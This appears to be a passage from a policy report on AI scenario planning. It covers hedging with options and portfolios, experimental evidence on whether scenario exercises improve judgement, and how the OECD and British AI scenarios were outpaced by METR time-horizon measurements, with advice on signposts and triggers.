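Other groups have looked for measures that are worth taking whatever happens. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sought labour policies that would work whether people excited about AI, people alarmed by it, or people who expect slow adoption proved right. In July 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and the Windfall Trust brought 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington. They worked backward from two very different AI futures to find actions worth taking that year in either case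 (Partnership on AI, *Planning for More Than One Future*). This is a good way to get people to agree on something, but it won't settle whether to restrict AI early, because that policy is valuable in some futures and harmful in others.

### Options

An option is a hedge that lets the government decide later. Suppose it passes a law now that allows it to restrict AI quickly, and then waits. Passing the law lowers its score by one point. For simplicity, assume again that AI will either stall or accelerate, with a 50% chance of each. If AI stalls, the government never uses the power and scores 10 − 1 = 9. If AI accelerates and the government notices in time, it restricts development and scores 7 − 1 = 6. If it notices too late, it scores −1.

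Waiting and early restriction both have an expected score of 5 here. If *q* is the chance of noticing in time, the law has an expected score of

*0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × [6q − (1 − q)] = 4 + 3.5q.*

That is more than 5 when *q* is above about 29%. If the government were sure to notice in time, the law would score 7.5, much better than either alternative. The calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that ministers will use the power when it is needed. A government that expects to hesitate should use a lower *q*.

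Agreeing beforehand on a trigger for revising plans can reduce hesitation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives two examples of observable triggers for plans that assume slow progress: AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The second would be a poor trigger for a law that takes a year to put into effect, because much of the danger may already have arrived.

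### Portfolios

A portfolio divides money or effort between actions that suit different scenarios. Whether this is better than preparing only for the most likely scenario depends on how returns change as spending increases.

Suppose a funder has £4 million for two research projects. One will help only if AI is easy to make safe, and the other only if it is hard. For illustration, suppose also that a project's value, if it helps, is the square root of the millions spent on it, so each extra pound adds less than the one before. Spending everything on one project gives a value of 2 in one case and nothing in the other. Splitting the money equally gives about 1.4 in both. The equal split is better than spending everything on one project unless the funder is more than about 71% sure which case is real.

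If returns didn't diminish, the funder would get the best expected value by giving everything to the project for the more likely case. If each project needed £3 million to achieve anything, splitting the money would waste all of it.

Anthropic used a portfolio of this kind in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), as Convergence Analysis describes. Anthropic divided possible futures into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases, based on how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It planned research to develop techniques for making AI safer and research to find better ways to tell how safe a system is.

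In the optimistic case, the techniques would help developers build beneficial systems, and the tests would show that those systems were safe. In the intermediate case, the techniques might prevent a catastrophe, and the tests would be essential for keeping the risk low. In the pessimistic case, the techniques would fail. Their failure would suggest that the problem couldn't be solved, and the tests would help Anthropic convince other people of this.

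Research on testing therefore looks valuable in all three cases, which makes it unusually attractive to someone who doesn't know which case is real. In the pessimistic case, though, it helps prevent a disaster only if the tests find the danger and companies and governments stop when they see the evidence.

The portfolio also has to include everything the company does, and Anthropic builds leading AI models as well as studying how to make them safe. Building them may help in the optimistic case, where better models bring large benefits and the safety techniques work. In the pessimistic case, it could bring the danger closer, and spending more on tests wouldn't necessarily make up for that. Unlike an investor hedging against the weather, an AI company can change which scenario it ends up in through its investments.

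## Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

A minister who scores policies in each scenario, or decides how much to spend on a hedge, relies on her own and her advisers' judgement. Planners often claim that working through scenarios improves this judgement, mainly by making people less sure of the future they already expect. Researchers have rarely tested this claim, although 38% of America's 1,000 largest companies said they used scenarios by 1981. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, and all three used students. They also mention a field study in which companies that planned with scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but that may be because successful companies do more planning.

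### The conjunction fallacy

In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported experiments that show how a scenario can mislead. They asked 245 students at a Canadian university how likely various events were in the coming year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The second event has to be less likely, because a hurricane or a burst dam could also cause such a flood. But students judging the earthquake flood gave an average estimate of 3.1%, compared with 2.2% from those judging a flood from any cause.

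Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

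This is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The causal link between the two seems to matter a lot. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a randomly chosen Mr. F., 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When they asked about Mr. F.'s heart attack and the age of an unrelated Mr. G., only 29% made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally consider how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the two occurring together.

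Scenario writers work hard to link causes to effects. As a result, an official who would have put the probability of loss of control at 5% might read the British scenario "Take-Off" and give its whole chain of events 10% (invented figures), even though it is only one way of losing control. An earlier section showed how quickly added details should lower a scenario's probability.

Rewording the question can help. Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued the fallacy can disappear when experimenters ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for percentages isn't enough, since 65% of the students in another of Tversky and Kahneman's groups still made the heart attack mistake when asked for them. A workshop leader could instead ask officials to imagine 100 ways the next four years might go, count those in which people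 lose control of an AI system, and then count how many of those had an arms race first. Anyone who understands the instructions will give a second number no higher than the first.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability, partly because scenarios tend to show outcomes that follow from a few likely steps. A careful plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and no single scenario captures the total risk. A government's plan for testing AI models could fail because of a missed email, a badly worded law or an expert on holiday, but scenarios are unlikely to focus on such small problems.

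### Do scenarios make people less confident?

Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reported two experiments on the ranges people put around their forecasts. According to Phadnis and colleagues, MBA students forecast quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choice, such as profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

Wider ranges are an improvement if the students' original ranges were too narrow, as people's often are. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges just because they had thought about the question for longer. A wide range also doesn't show good judgement by itself, since a prediction that unemployment will be between 0% and 100% is always right. To test for improvement, researchers would have to wait for the results and check whether, for example, students' 90% ranges contained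 the right answer about 90% of the time.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) got the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population 50 years ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results of the two experiments may have differed because only one had a control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subjects. The control group makes Kuhn and Sniezek's result more trustworthy, though few ministers need forecasts of this kind.

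The third student experiment, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, people may prefer a policy that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" to one that "loses 400 of 600". The reduction is real evidence of better judgement, because a sensible person should treat equivalent descriptions alike. The students also rated their decisions as better after using scenarios, but this is much weaker evidence, since people tend to think well of a decision they have just put effort into.

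### What happened to Tetlock's foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting and scoring experts' forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts he called "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, forecast worse than "foxes", who combined many smaller ideas and were more willing to change their minds. When Tetlock put some of the experts through a scenario exercise, the foxes lost their advantage.

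In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then asked about many more specific futures, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities for these added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes.

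Experts can scale their probabilities down so that they add up to 100% again, but this doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up and a 70% chance that it doesn't (these figures are invented). She then considers six ways it could break up and gives each 15%, which comes to 90%. She also considers several ways it could stay together, which come to 60%. The total is 150%, so she divides everything by 1.5. Her estimate of the chance of a break-up has doubled to 60%, even though she has only imagined it in more detail.

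Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes, whose accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level after they adjusted their totals. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that the error was worst among foxes who specialised in the subject. Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, and Caplan reports that the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

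Canada has not broken up, and any exercise that makes dramatic change seem likelier will reduce accuracy when little changes. If Tetlock had asked in 1988 whether the Soviet Union would break up, the same exercise might have improved the forecasts. Most of the AI predictions that Todd checked were too slow, so making dramatic change seem likelier could have improved some of those too. Any such improvement would have been luck, though, and probabilities that add up to 209% are wrong whatever happens.

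Planners who leave scenarios unranked never see totals like these, because nobody writes the numbers down. Their readers may still believe too strongly in each scenario.

### Experts with real investments to judge

Phadnis and colleagues held three workshops for American transport agencies that had to decide what to build for the next 30 years. The agencies invited experts on the region, including company executives, government planners and academics. Each expert filled in a questionnaire, spent a morning on one of three or four scenarios, and then filled in the questionnaire again. In the afternoon the groups compared results across all the scenarios, and everyone answered the questionnaire a third time.

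In a scenario exercise at an ocean port, experts judged 15 possible investments. Nearly 70% of their judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, counting changes in either the recommendation or the confidence in it. But average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. A workshop at a state transport department gave a similar result. Scenarios evidently don't make experts less confident across the board, although planners often hope they will.

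The morning's results are worrying because, when the port experts changed their judgements, they tended to move towards investments that suited their scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable, against 47% overall. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, against 53% overall. Some of this was probably learning, but the researchers had assigned the experts to scenarios largely at random, so an expert had no reason to think her own scenario was likelier than the others. She may have changed her advice about a rail line because of the scenario she happened to be given. The effect may be partly an artefact, because the same experts voted on which investments were useful. If a department shows its staff only one AI scenario, their views are likely to drift towards policies that suit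 it.

At the third workshop, 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The share of their recommendations for the least flexible strategy, building specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. The share for the two most flexible of the four strategies rose from 20% to 34%.

This is encouraging, because these were experienced people considering real investments, and a flexible plan is often useful when the future is unclear. However, the study had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. The experts could also easily have guessed which answer the organisers would like, since the questionnaire included information on which strategies were more flexible, and the workshop was largely about how an investment can be useful in one future and wasteful in another. The statistical test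 treated the 351 recommendations as independent although they came from only 27 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Flexibility is not always wise, either. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many experts may have stuck with specific projects because American infrastructure was so poor that it needed work in any scenario. A government that keeps its options open on AI for too long could lose the useful ones.

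### Who benefits from a scenario workshop?

Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by using one bias against another. People are too confident in the future they expect, but a good story about a different future makes it seem more likely, because of the conjunction fallacy. If he was right, the benefit depends on how overconfident a person is at the start.

Suppose the evidence supports a 15% chance of an AI take-off by 2030 (an invented figure). One official thinks the chance is 2%. A workshop raises her estimate to 12%, so her error falls from 13 percentage points to 3. Her colleague, who has read widely, already thinks the chance is 15%. The same workshop raises his estimate to 40%, which is 25 points too high. The workshop has increased their average error from 6.5 points to 14, though both would probably say they found it eye-opening.

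This fits most of the findings. Schoemaker's students may have started out too confident, while Tetlock's foxes were already open-minded and became too open-minded. It doesn't explain why Kuhn and Sniezek's students became more confident, unless a vivid scenario made a distant future easier to picture.

Unfortunately, the people who most need a workshop may be the hardest to move. Collins concludes that Tetlock's exercise confused the foxes without opening the hedgehogs' minds. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to reject suggestions that history could easily have gone another way. In the port workshop, only 37% of the judgements that experts had made with complete certainty changed after one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgements. (Some of that difference may be mechanical,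 since someone who is already certain can't become more so.)

A workshop leader could limit the damage by asking for estimates before anyone reads a scenario. If an official's estimate for a take-off has tripled by the afternoon, the leader can ask her what she learned that justifies the increase. "I hadn't realised that models could behave differently in tests" is a good answer. If she can only say that the story was convincing, she should probably return to her first estimate.

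### Role-playing the future of AI

In a role-play exercise, people act out a scenario and their decisions help determine how it ends. Avin surveyed the tools for exploring AI futures and concluded that realistic, well-researched role-plays were getting too little attention. His survey led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and AI companies and decide what to develop and whether to cooperate.

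Role-play can show people how they might act under competitive pressure, which a written scenario can't. Someone who reads in "Take-Off" that competition leads companies to neglect safety may feel sure that she would behave better, but she might neglect it herself when playing against a rival. Opposing players can also invent strategies that no scenario writer would have thought of. Avin warns that gaps in the group's knowledge can derail the discussion and that the exercise depends heavily on the experts and facilitators available.

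In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they have run. They reported that AI races were destabilising, that players' international agreements were often hard to sustain, and that cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of a game. They also thought the game was effective at showing participants how complicated AI governance is.

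These are reasonable ideas for a government to consider, but they are weak evidence about the real world. Designers decide how dangerous it is to rush, and if their rules make rushing dangerous, teams that rush will tend to do badly. Forty-three games with similar rules can therefore all reflect the same assumption. The players' behaviour is more informative, since the rules don't determine whether people trust one another. Even so, a civil servant playing the president of China for an afternoon knows much less than the real president and doesn't face the consequences of the decisions.

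Participants' reports have the same weakness as the self-ratings in Meissner and Wulf's experiment. A player who says the game changed how she thinks about AI is probably telling the truth, but her new opinion could be worse than her old one. She has also just watched a vivid disaster unfold from causes she helped create, and these are close to ideal conditions for the conjunction fallacy.

### Have the British scenarios changed any policies?

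The Government Office for Science says that departments across government used its first set of AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the set is in regular demand. This is good evidence that officials like the scenarios. To show that the scenarios improved policy, the office would need to name a decision that a department changed because of them, say what the department had planned before, and give some reason to think the new decision was better.

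The health department put real effort into adapting the 2026 scenarios, so it presumably expected to learn something. But a department can adapt scenarios carefully and then carry on with the policy it already had. Keeping the policy may also be reasonable if it did well in every scenario, so counting changed decisions would miss some of the benefit.

The office hopes for a better understanding of AI across government and for more robust policies. It could measure both.

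### What would a good test look like?

To test whether scenario exercises improve judgement, researchers would randomly assign half of a large number of policy teams to a scenario workshop. The other half should spend the same day in an ordinary briefing on the same evidence about AI. Without that briefing, any difference between the groups might come from the evidence or from a day away from routine work, rather than from the scenarios.

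Accuracy is the easiest thing to measure. Each official could forecast whether 20 events will happen within a year, such as a developer releasing a model with certain abilities, and researchers could compare the groups' Brier scores. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training course this way in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments. The course took less than an hour and taught people to avoid common biases. It improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over a control group, which would reduce a score of 0.200 to between 0.188 and 0.178. A full-day scenario workshop that improved accuracy by less than that would need some other benefit to justify the extra time.

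Scenario exercises might improve judgement by widening the range of options that officials consider. To test this, researchers could ask teams to list possible responses to a problem, then have outside experts rate the responses without knowing which teams had used scenarios. The experts should rate the quality of the options as well as count them, because a team can easily produce a long list of bad ideas.

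Testing how quickly teams respond requires surprising them. Six months after the workshop, researchers could present each team with a realistic emergency, such as a stolen AI model spreading online, and time how long it takes to reach a decision that experts consider adequate. This would be the closest thing to a fair test of the claim that scenarios helped Shell's managers react faster to the oil crisis.

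Researchers would also record each team's plans and budget beforehand and check them again after a year. The comparison group is essential because plans change even without an exercise. In the port workshop, most of the experts' judgements changed, but nobody knows how many would have changed if the experts had filled in the questionnaire twice without the workshop.

The main obstacle to testing this is finding enough teams. Suppose 20% of teams would substantially change a plan within a year anyway, and scenarios raise this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 80 teams that use the scenarios and 80 that don't. Britain may not have 160 teams working on AI policy, but the trial could include teams whose work is affected by AI, such as those responsible for schools and pensions. Researchers would also need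 teams that hadn't used the scenarios yet, and the British office wants every department to use them as a shared baseline. The office could hold its workshops in a random order and compare the early teams with those still waiting.

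## What happens when AI moves faster than the scenarios?

Teams that wait a year to hold their workshop might find the scenarios out of date. When the OECD paper came out in February 2026, AI was about to overtake the lowest of its scenarios, and the British office's first set was in print for only 14 months.

### The arithmetic behind the OECD scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues made their scenarios concrete by extending a trend in the "time horizon". This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. For its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long experts take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at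 which the curve crosses 50%.

The OECD team started from 137 minutes, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, and a doubling time of seven months. (One passage in the paper gives 217 minutes. This is probably a slip, since METR's figure was 2 hours and 17 minutes.) The team then applied a different rule in each scenario:

- Progress Stalls: the horizon doubles once more and stops.
- Progress Slows: each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
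- Progress Continues: every doubling takes seven months.
- Progress Accelerates: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before it, then *n* doublings take

*d × (rⁿ − 1) ÷ (r − 1)* months.

For "Progress Slows", *d* is 7 and *r* is 1.3. The first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, about 43 months in total, and the fifth would take another 20. The paper uses information up to October 2025, about 56 months before mid-2030, which leaves time for about 4.7 doublings.

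| Scenario | Doublings in 56 months | Calculated horizon | OECD's figure for mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 4.7 | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 15.3 | about 90,000 hours | more than 1 month |

The calculated values match the OECD's if the team rounded down. The check doesn't work for every kind of task. For navigating websites, the horizon starts at 2.5 minutes and doubles every five months, so steady growth gives about 4 days, but Hobbs and colleagues list 14. Their figure would fit a starting date about nine months earlier, so they may have used a different starting date for each kind of task.

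The OECD team equates a month with 43,830 minutes, which makes each day 24 hours long, but METR's minutes are minutes of work. "24 days" therefore means 585 hours of work, or almost fifteen 40-hour weeks. The scenario describes tasks that would take a person roughly a month. On the same trend, AI would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) in about May 2029, a year before the scenario's date.

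The rule for "Progress Accelerates" can't hold for long. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, and the formula gives an infinite time horizon in August 2031. The team doesn't extend any trend past a time horizon of one month, because it thinks the measure stops being useful there. It also calls the 10% "relatively arbitrary". At 30%, this scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3%, in 2034.

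### Had AI already passed the plateau?

In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, AI's time horizon levels off at 274 minutes, twice its starting value. In November 2025, a month after the paper's cut-off, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Neither METR nor the OECD team compares these figures with the plateau, and the comparison needs care because METR changed its tasks in between.

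METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. These are the relevant figures in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Plateau, at twice GPT-5 | 274 | 428 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Opus 4.5 is slightly above the plateau on the older tasks but well below it on the newer ones, because the change in tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%. The plateau is inside the interval for Opus 4.5 on both sets of tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, so a lead of 15 minutes means very little.

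METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later reported that fixing a modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, below the plateau on either set of tasks.

Opus 4.5 was also less impressive at an 80% success rate. METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gives it an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. That is one minute longer than GPT-5's and about half the 52 minutes at which *Progress Stalls* would level off.

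The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. Even if the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 were reduced by 20%, its horizon would be 9.6 hours, which is still above the roughly 7 hours in the higher version of the plateau. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April, and just over 3 hours by May. Leading systems therefore probably passed the plateau between February and April 2026, when officials were first reading the paper.

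This didn't require unexpectedly fast progress. At one doubling every seven months, AI would have reached 274 minutes in May 2026, three months after publication. The team set its lower bound only one doubling above the best system it knew of, and more than half of the seven months needed for that doubling had passed before the paper appeared.

The plateau may still be useful outside software. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. A ministry planning for care homes could therefore learn something from "Progress Stalls" as written, but one planning for programmers needs a version in which AI stalls at a higher level.

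### What does it mean for progress to continue?

The OECD's seven months is the average doubling time since 2019. METR's more recent figures are much shorter, and they depend on the starting year and the tasks:

| Period | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the top-right figure uses their old estimates.)

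If the horizon kept doubling every 109 days, by mid-2030 it would have doubled about 15.7 times, slightly more than in "Progress Accelerates". AI could therefore improve at the same steady rate as in 2024 and 2025, and an official would still end up in the scenario named for acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues couldn't have used these figures, which METR published three months after their cut-off. But the meaning of "continues" will change each time someone measures the trend again. A title that gave the rate, such as "Doubles every seven months", would be duller but would avoid this problem.

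The new measurements also reveal a gap between the third and fourth scenarios. The calculated horizon grows 10 to 13 times with each step from the first scenario to the third, but about 155 times from the third to the fourth. If the horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will fall in that gap by mid-2030, at tasks of more than two and a half working years. The gap was a minor omission when seven months looked like the normal doubling time, but it matters more now that the recent trend is faster, because a government might want to plan for AI that can run a long project but can't do the work of someone's whole career.

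METR thinks the newer tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the apparent speed-up. Someone updating the scenarios should compare models on the same tasks before concluding that progress has sped up.

### How the British scenarios aged

The British office wrote its first scenarios in 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on METR's newer tasks. The office published them in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR added to its chart that month, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the same tasks, about 17 times as long. By the time the office replaced the scenarios in June 2026, the horizon had grown at least 16-fold again.

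The low end of the capability scale became the most outdated. In the first set of scenarios, the lowest outcome for 2030 was AI that responds only when called on, with a person overseeing it. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was describing existing systems as increasingly autonomous agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention.

"Slow Burn" replaced "AI Disappoints" as the slow scenario, but its AI is far beyond today's. It writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Groups of agents plan, delegate and check one another's work. A department that noted in 2025 that its policy worked in the slow scenario can't apply that result to the new set, because a policy that works in "AI Disappoints" may not work in "Slow Burn".

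AI should take longer to exceed the higher minimum capability in the British scenarios, but they don't cover an early halt in progress. Progress in "Slow Burn" doesn't slow until after 2028. If actual progress stopped next year, AI in 2030 would be less capable than in any of the British scenarios. The OECD set had the opposite problem, with a minimum so low that AI exceeded it almost immediately.

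A fixed lower bound that will still be above the best systems in three years has to be well above them now, which leaves out the possibility that progress stops soon. A less advanced one would go out of date sooner. Planners could avoid both problems by defining the lower bound relative to the day someone uses it: "AI in 2030 is no better than the best system available today." An official who read the report in 2028 would have to fill in that year's systems and write some of the story herself, but the lower bound would never go out of date.

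### Checking a story with dates in it

Özcan and colleagues published their scenarios in July 2025 and dated many of the events, so readers can already check some of them. "The Plateau" includes several claims about 2026.

In it, coding agents become as routine in software teams as version-control tools by mid-year. That seems roughly right, since the British office wrote in June that AI had already transformed software development.

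It also has developers training the largest public models with well over 10²⁷ computing operations by then. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies often keep such figures secret. Hobbs and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power went into GPT-5.

The scenario's central claim is that by late 2026, AI progress has levelled off and a shortage of investment is stopping companies from training larger models. So far this looks wrong. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in May. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, which doesn't suggest a shortage. In the scenario, talk of an AI arms race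 between America and China has also largely faded, whereas the British office expects their competition to continue.

This doesn't make the Centre's set of scenarios a bad one, because the five contradict one another and most of them have to be wrong about any given year. The scenarios include dates, so readers can find out which ones are wrong and stop planning around failed predictions, such as a plateau in 2026.

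Planners can also keep the parts of a scenario that don't depend on its date. In one ending, a research group strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and hackers use copies of it to overwhelm small companies and local governments. The plot depends on a capable open-weight model and weak defences, and it works at least as well if AI progress never levelled off. A security ministry could drop the first half of the story and set the rest earlier.

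### When the yardstick breaks

METR can place the 50% point accurately only if models fail at plenty of its longest tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% at some length beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to guess where. The newer set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

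METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called this larger set "nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The calculated horizons for the OECD's four scenarios in mid-2030 are 4.6, 58, 585 and about 90,000 hours, so three of the four are beyond the range that METR can measure. The OECD team expected the measure to stop being useful at one month, which it counts as about 730 hours. METR's tasks ran out at roughly a forty-fifth of that length.

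When a measure stops working, progress can also appear to have stalled. In August 2026, the latest model in METR's list of updates was still Mythos Preview, from May. Someone who watched only that list would have seen three months without a new record. But METR hadn't published horizons for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems. An official who missed this warning might have concluded that the "Progress Stalls" scenario was coming true, even though AI had moved beyond it a few months earlier.

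### Would outcomes age better than benchmarks?

The British office's new scenarios describe outcomes in 2030, including how far people keep an advantage over AI at different cognitive tasks. The office decided not to track advances in individual models because such details could soon be outdated. Even after METR has replaced its current tasks, it will still make sense to ask whether an AI system can negotiate a contract as well as a skilled person.

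Outcomes are harder to check, though. Two honest officials could disagree about whether AI "matches most humans at most cognitive tasks", but not about whether a score had passed 50%. Outcomes can also arrive too late to serve as a warning. By the time employment figures show that AI has displaced junior accountants, a retraining scheme for them is overdue. Planners can get around both problems by writing the scenarios in terms of outcomes and using measurements to tell which scenario is approaching.

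### Designing a signpost

A signpost can show whether an assumption is failing. It can also show which scenario the world is moving towards, but only if it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. "AI gets better at programming" is a poor signpost for the British set because it happens in all five scenarios. An agreement among allied countries on safety standards is much better because it distinguishes "Augmented Growth" from "Transformation Economy", two scenarios in which AI is equally capable.

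A signpost also needs a trigger, meaning a threshold with an action attached, and the threshold should depend on how long the action takes. Suppose a labour ministry wants retraining courses ready by the time AI can complete tasks of 160 hours, and needs 12 months to set them up (these figures are invented). If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the ministry has to start when it reaches

*160 × 2^(−12/d)* hours.

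That is about 49 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 20 hours if it is four months, and 10 hours if it is three months, which is close to METR's latest estimate. So the right time to start could have been February 2026, with Opus 4.6, when AI was still a long way from doing a month's work.

Testing a model also takes METR at least one or two weeks, and it sometimes publishes the result much later. If the result reached the ministry a month late, the ministry would have to lower its 20-hour threshold to about 17 hours to make up for the delay. Both thresholds are above the 16 hours that METR can reliably measure, so the ministry would need another measure or an earlier trigger.

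The ministry must also decide which number to compare with the threshold. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings. If the ministry acts when the top of such an interval crosses the threshold instead of waiting for the bottom, it will act about two doublings earlier, or about eight months if the doubling time is four months. It will also have more false alarms. It could use the top for cheap steps that are easy to undo, such as drafting a course, and wait for the bottom before closing a college.

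Every trigger should include a rule for when the measurement fails. If METR can say only that a model's horizon is "at least 16 hours", a ministry waiting for a reading of 20 might wait forever. The ministry could treat the threshold as crossed unless someone can show otherwise, or switch to a backup named in advance. That backup should use a different kind of evidence, such as records of what AI does in real workplaces. Naam argues that those records show much shorter tasks, which is a good reason to collect them, because a ministry that watched only test scores could spend money responding to a change that hadn't reached employers.

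Scenarios in which AI progress is slow need signposts too. A year without a new record would be a reasonable sign of a stall if someone had tested every leading model on tasks hard enough to reveal an improvement.

### How often should planners revise a set?

The British office took about three years to replace the scenarios it wrote in 2023. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years, eightfold in one year, and a little less than threefold in six months.

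Rewriting everything twice a year would be exhausting, since more than 70 experts contributed to the first British set and departments need time to adapt each new version. A constantly changing set would also fail as the shared baseline the office wants. The office could keep the stories for two years and update only the measurements, the lower bound and the signposts every six months. It could also promise an immediate review if a leading system passes the lowest scenario, so that officials don't keep testing policies against a future that can no longer happen.

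An expiry date would be easy to add to the cover. Departments tend to keep using documents that nobody has withdrawn, and a minister who sees "do not use after June 2027" will at least ask for the new one. The office already compares its two sets of scenarios in an annex, which helps departments find the tests they need to repeat.

### Is retiring a scenario a way of ranking it?

If the OECD withdrew the 274-minute version of "Progress Stalls" because AI had passed it, the OECD would mostly be reporting a fact, but it would also be assuming that systems available now will still be available in 2030. A worldwide ban could make them unavailable, though the open-weight copies already in circulation make that unlikely.

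The British office went further when it omitted a stall scenario from its new set. No observation had ruled out AI staying at its 2026 level, so the omission was a judgement about likelihood.

Using signposts to retire scenarios involves the same kind of judgement. Suppose the chance of seeing a 12-hour time horizon in early 2026 was 5% if AI was heading for a stall and 60% if rapid progress was going to continue (invented figures). Seeing one should then make a stall 12 times less likely relative to continued progress. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now put the odds at 12 to 1 against a stall and might retire that scenario, but someone who had thought a stall four times as likely would put them at only 3 to 1 against and should certainly keep it. Planners therefore can't decide whether to retire the scenario without saying how likely they thought a stall was before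 they saw the signpost.

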